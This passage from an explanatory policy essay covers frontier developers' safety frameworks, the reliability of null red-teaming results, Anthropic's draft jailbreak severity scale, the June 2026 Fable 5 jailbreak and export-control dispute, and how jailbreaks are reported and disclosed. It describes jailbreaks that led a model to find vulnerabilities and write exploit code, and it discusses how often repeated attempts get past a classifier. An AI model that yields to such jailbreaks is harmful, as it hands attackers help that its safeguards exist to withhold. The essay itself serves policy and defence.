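The policy sets no minimum number of testing hours and no maximum success rate. Anthropic publishes its overall risk assessment every three to six months, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic must arrange an outside review when a report covers models that have crossed a threshold for automating AI research and also leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. It must also arrange a review, public or private, if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it briefs on these reports, asks for one.

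Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model with "High" capability until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the higher "Critical" level, safeguards must also meet this standard during development. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. The objection is fair, because two people could disagree about whether the same null result met the standard, and the wording wouldn't settle it. The requirement may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

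Laws mostly build on these companies' safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) studied 12 of them and observed that new legislation increasingly uses the frameworks to hold companies accountable by including them in reporting requirements. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. The EU's AI Act goes further on testing by requiring providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply.

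OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU code. Both can require a developer to describe its evidence, but neither sets a level of jailbreak resistance that a biological safeguard must reach. A developer could therefore comply even if its search was weak, as long as it reported the search accurately.

### Whether to rely on a null result

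The best reason to rely on null results is that attacking a safeguard is the most direct way to learn how hard it is to break. If ten independent specialists with inside information spend weeks attacking a safeguard and fail, most hobbyists will probably fail too. A developer that ignored this evidence would have to treat a carefully defended model like one that attackers can break in ten minutes, and would have less reason to pay for better defences.

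However, attacks continue after the test ends. If 10,000 curious users each spent an hour a month trying to break a model, their combined effort would pass 3,000 hours in the first ten days. Most of those hours would achieve little, but a few might come from people more skilled than anyone the developer hired. Attackers can also use ideas that didn't exist at the time of the test. Estimating danger from how hard a model is to break remains largely guesswork, and Google DeepMind's researchers wrote in 2025 that relating the two needed more research.

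A null result can justify releasing a model if the developer keeps searching and can respond faster than an attacker can finish a project. It is a poor reason to stop reviewing accounts, because account review matters most when the other safeguards have failed without anyone noticing. Developers should treat each null result as valid only until a set date, and test again sooner if they retrain a classifier or someone breaks a similar system.

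## Rating a jailbreak, repairing it and deciding what to publish

When a search finds a jailbreak, the developer has to decide how urgently to respond, which depends only partly on whether the jailbreak is universal. A universal jailbreak of an outdated model may matter little, and even a jailbreak that works on a single question could give a capable group the one answer it was missing.

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and the public lost access to Anthropic's newest model for more than two weeks. The jailbreak and the rating scale that Anthropic drafted afterwards both concern cyberattacks, but they are also of some use for thinking about biology.

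### Four scores and five levels

Security specialists have a common scale for software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, but nothing similar existed for jailbreaks. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of one, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Anthropic is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use its Mythos models to find and fix flaws in their own software. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes:

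| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or public tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many distinct tasks or targets it works on | It works on one vulnerability | It works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the known method into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
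| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the method | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public |

Breadth is Anthropic's name here for universality, which therefore counts as one consideration among four.

The assessor adds up the scores to get a level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. On a scale like that, adding scores amounts to multiplying the quantities behind them. If *G*, *B*, *W* and *D* are the underlying sizes of the four factors, then:

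log(*G* × *B* × *W* × *D*) = log *G* + log *B* + log *W* + log *D*

A jailbreak twice as useful to attackers as another and three times as easy to obtain would then be about six times as dangerous. Anthropic calls its scale only "logarithmic in spirit", so these factors are not exact.

If capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, while a jailbreak that produces an attack example found in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

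The rating also depends on when the jailbreak is used. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have given attackers something no other tool could. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because scanners now detect the flaw.

The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can't lower but may raise if they think the scores understate the danger, for instance because one output is grave enough to need a response on its own, or because no repair is possible soon. Without this rule, a narrow jailbreak with a disastrous output could get a low rating, since it would score nothing for breadth. But the rule leaves the most important cases to the judgment of whoever does the rating, and a developer rating its own product has an interest in keeping the level low.

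A jailbreak that a trusted tester reports in confidence scores zero for discoverability, and the same jailbreak gets the maximum score once someone posts it online. That is a reasonable measure of the current danger, but a low score would be a bad reason to schedule a slow repair, because a jailbreak can leak in minutes and retraining a classifier takes longer.

### Applying the scale to biology

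Capability gain matters at least as much in biology but is much harder to measure. A security tester can run a model's code against a practice system to see whether it works, then make the same request to weaker models. Biologists can compare several models' written answers, but confirming that a dangerous answer is correct might require dangerous laboratory work. Anthropic also reserves the top score for expert-level outputs or help that significantly speeds up experts, whereas biological safeguards were designed mainly with novices in mind. A biological version of this axis would need to give high scores to help that lets a novice succeed, even if an expert would learn nothing from it.

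Breadth probably deserves more weight in biology than in cybersecurity, because a weapons project needs many answers, whereas a single working exploit can be enough to attack thousands of computers. Anthropic makes the related point in its draft that when harm depends on completing several steps, a broader jailbreak is more likely to cover them all.

Ease of weaponization is the axis that transfers least well from cyberattacks to biology. In a cyberattack, the model's output may itself be the weapon, so Anthropic can define this axis by how much skill with language models an attacker needs. In biology, someone still has to carry out the model's answer in a laboratory. A single score would mix the effort of getting the answer with the much larger effort of using it, and could make every biological jailbreak look mild. Scoring the two separately would be better. Discoverability needs hardly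 any change, since people post and trade prompts in the same way whatever the subject.

The draft has no axis for how long misuse takes or whether the damage can be undone. An attacker can use a software exploit the same day, while a biological project takes weeks or months, so a developer has a better chance of fixing a biological jailbreak before anyone finishes. But fixing the jailbreak can't undo the release of a pathogen. A developer may therefore have somewhat longer to repair a biological jailbreak but should demand stronger evidence that the repair works.

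Some invented biological finds show how far breadth and severity can separate:

| Find | Capability gain | Breadth | Discoverability | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public universal jailbreak of an outdated model | None | High | High | Record it; free models already give the same help |
| Confidential jailbreak that yields one answer available nowhere else | Very high | Very low | Low | Urgent repair, despite a low total |
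| Confidential universal jailbreak of a leading model | High | High | Low | Urgent repair |
| The same universal jailbreak after a leak | High | High | High | Immediate restrictions, then repair |

### Amazon's report and the export controls

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and released Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

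*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those of Anthropic's competitors, were a concern.

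The next evening the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get government approval before giving any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the order covered its own foreign employees, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 pm.

The government had a serious argument. Anthropic itself had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release without safeguards, and the safeguards had failed in some way within days. Digital Today reports that the National Security Agency reviewed Amazon's findings before the administration acted. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites an official who said that no other model exceeded the bar Mythos had set. If that was right, a small hole in Fable 5's defences might matter more than a large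 one in a weaker model's. On 12 June, nobody could be sure how broadly the method would work.

Officials also objected to Anthropic's attitude. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the risk and refused to fix the jailbreak, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a quick fix or a pause would have prevented the dispute.

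The government and Anthropic disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A senior official told Politico, in a remark quoted by IAPP, that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". Anthropic's side says that the government called at 1 pm on Friday, gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models, and didn't explain the threat. Both versions may be incomplete, since Axios also reports that an official described hours of talks earlier that day.

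The jailbreak probably wasn't the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that Anthropic had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the White House had raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company, according to Fortune (2026).

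Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. In its later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also named eight models it had tested on the exploit demonstration, and all of them could reproduce it, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

Some outsiders agreed. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". It relied on powers not designed for AI systems the public uses online. By contrast, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable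 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) described Fable 5 as a supposedly safe model whose restriction people had bypassed within days.

Anthropic's comparison with other models is the right kind of evidence, but it is stronger evidence about what Amazon's researchers obtained than about the most a more ambitious attacker could have obtained with the same method. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government for two weeks. On the scale Anthropic published in July, a jailbreak like this would score zero or close to it. But Anthropic drafted that scale after the dispute, so the low score doesn't independently confirm its position.

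The dispute ended when the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases. Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considers both extraordinarily strong. If so, the old safeguards were already good, and the main change was that officials could point to a specific repair.

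Whether a jailbreak was universal had little effect on which model was taken offline, as the case of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, reports that the model went public in July as Washington lifted a restriction on access to it, even though the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks. The newsletter calls this the same pattern that had forced Fable 5 offline. That is misleading, because nobody had shown the Fable 5 jailbreak to be universal. If officials had considered only breadth, they would have had more reason to withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference in treatment is easier to defend if they were judging how dangerous each model would be without safeguards, but Anthropic points out that governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

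Anthropic also used the episode to describe a less serious category than the narrow jailbreak. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests that are probably harmless and that the classifiers block as a safety margin. Anthropic puts Amazon's finding in this category. A bypass is more alarming when the margin is narrower. When Fable 5 blocked almost all biology, getting it to explain a blood test could count as a "jailbreak". Since Anthropic narrowed the margin in August, an attacker who gets only slightly past the classifier is more likely to reach research that could also help make a weapon.

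### From a private report to a retest

A tester who finds a method that gets detailed answers to most of a developer's biological target questions can easily report it if they belong to a bounty programme. Outside these programmes, reporting can be hard. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

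Both writers have an interest in better reporting channels, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. But that interest does not easily account for the difference they point out between Anthropic's rules for cyber and biological jailbreaks. Since the Fable 5 dispute, anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of that model without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The biological programme allows none of this without Anthropic's consent.

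The developer then tries to reproduce the result. Language models give varying answers to the same prompt, so one screenshot is weak evidence. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reporters state how often the bad output appears. The frequency matters because a jailbreak that works 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row. A developer would need 59 tries to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it work at least once. In biology, a specialist also has to judge whether the answers are as dangerous as they look.

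When a jailbreak of a leading model is confirmed, the developer should contain it without waiting for a proper repair. The developer can lower the classifier's threshold, send a whole class of biology questions to a weaker model, or suspend the accounts involved. Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 showed that a company can block nearly all biology and keep the rest of the product running. Anthropic has promised to start preliminary measures immediately for the most severe class of jailbreaks, notify the government about significant jailbreaks, and watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

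After engineers retrain the classifier on variants of the jailbreak, they have to check that it still catches harmful requests and still allows ordinary biology questions. The second check matters because the easiest way to stop an attack is to block everything that resembles it. Anthropic did the first check when it loosened its biology classifier in August, verifying that the new version still caught harmful and dual-use research.

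The original tester should then attack the system again, along with people who haven't seen the first method. Even if a repair stops 99 per cent of attempts, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once, assuming each attempt is independent. Anthropic says that what gets past its repaired cyber classifier isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. A developer would have to establish this separately for biology, and would also want its monitoring to notice the failed attempts.

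The remaining job is to find out whether anyone used the jailbreak before the repair. Anthropic requires its customers to let it keep Fable 5 data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. Use more than 30 days earlier may leave no trace. Even with the records, the search is difficult. Suppose that 20 of 5 million stored biology conversations used the jailbreak, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 0.1 per cent of the others. It would flag about 5,000 innocent conversations along with 18 real ones. If reading only the conversations where the model gave a suspicious answer removed 99 per cent of the false alarms, reviewers would have about 68 left to read.

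### Repairing more than one prompt

A classifier that blocks the reported prompt may miss the same idea in different words. Timm and colleagues expected developers to have blocked the exact prompts already in circulation, so they adapted most of the methods in their study instead of copying them, and found that the underlying ideas often still worked.

Developers and testers disagree about how much of this can be fixed. Google has said that jailbreaks require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and gives this as a reason for not running a disclosure programme for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. FAR.AI's comparison of four models partly supports them. Two of the models withstood every attack in the collection, so at least some companies had blocked whole families of known attacks.

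Google may still be right about attacks that nobody has thought of yet. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's work with OpenAI and Anthropic, Davies says attackers and defenders evolve together, with more sophisticated attacks appearing as defences improve. A repair that covers today's variants can be well worth making even if it isn't permanent.

Someone who finds a flaw usually keeps it private for a limited time while the developer fixes it. This doesn't work for an open-weight model, because an attacker who has already downloaded it can keep the unrepaired copy, and the jailbreak will still work on that copy however long the finder waits.

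### What to publish, and to whom

Publishing a jailbreak in full lets other developers check whether it works on their models, lets independent researchers confirm that it does what its finder claims, and informs customers that the product is less safe than they thought. It also pressures a company that has ignored private warnings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may be reluctant to acknowledge reports because a written record of a known risk could help someone who later sues them.

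Attackers get the same information and can use it immediately. They also learn from a full publication which kinds of variation to try after the first repair. In ordinary computer security, defenders often need technical details to protect their own machines. The public has much less use for a working biological jailbreak, because only the model's developer can retrain its classifiers, and people can know that a safeguard failed without seeing the forbidden answers.

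Keeping jailbreaks completely secret is also hard to justify. The agreement for Anthropic's biological bounty restricts disclosure even of jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that neither this agreement nor OpenAI's clearly allows a tester to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, has questioned why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organization about its flaws.

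FAR.AI published the overall results of its comparison of four models but left out operational details about the successful jailbreaks. Before publication, it gave the developers an unredacted copy so that they could correct errors and improve their defences. Governments, AI safety institutes, other frontier developers and established security researchers can request the full version by stating who they are and what they want it for.

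This allows some independent checking without making the method public. But a vetted reader can leak a document, a talented newcomer may not count as "established", and FAR.AI decides for itself what is safe to print. For biology, these drawbacks seem worth accepting. A company can publish the useful facts without printing a prompt: that a jailbreak existed, which model it affected, how serious it was and how long the repair took.

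Barton-Cooper and Gleave want non-disclosure agreements to require testers to keep prompts and harmful answers secret, but let them describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set period. Testers could also warn governments and other affected developers at any time. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, alert every affected company at once and publish statistics. They model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988.

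In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) describe FLARE-AI, a free tool that turns one report into a form suitable for every affected developer. They estimate that reporting a flaw separately to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. When FLARE-AI launched in July, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports through it.

### The jailbreak that Pliny withheld

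Many people who jailbreak models don't belong to any programme and announce their results on social media. One of the best known, who goes by Pliny, claimed in July 2026 to have a universal jailbreak but withheld the method.

In June, a hacker claimed a jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. On 30 June, the company still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model. Such disputes are hard for outsiders to settle, because the finder and the developer may define a jailbreak differently and neither wants to show the evidence.

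Nobody seems to have publicly confirmed Pliny's claim. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't mention it in their August article on disclosure, and neither does Anthropic in its August post on biological safeguards. The claim is untested, but it could be true. A skilled person could well have found something, and the UK AI Security Institute's record makes a universal jailbreak of a leading model quite believable.

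If the jailbreak worked, withholding the method from the public was the responsible choice, since a post would have given it to everyone at once. But withholding it made people safer only if the developer received it. Engineers could then repair the weakness, and Pliny lost only some attention. Without the method, the developer had only a rumour to work from, and the weakness remained for the next person to find.

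A finder can support such a claim without publishing the method. One way is to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompt, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but lets the finder prove later that the prompt existed when the fingerprint was published. This shows possession, but to show that the prompt works, an independent group would have to run it on target questions the finder had never seen, compare the answers with those of an unguarded model, and announce only the result. A clearinghouse could offer this service to people who won't sign a company's agreement, and could send the prompt to the developer the same day.
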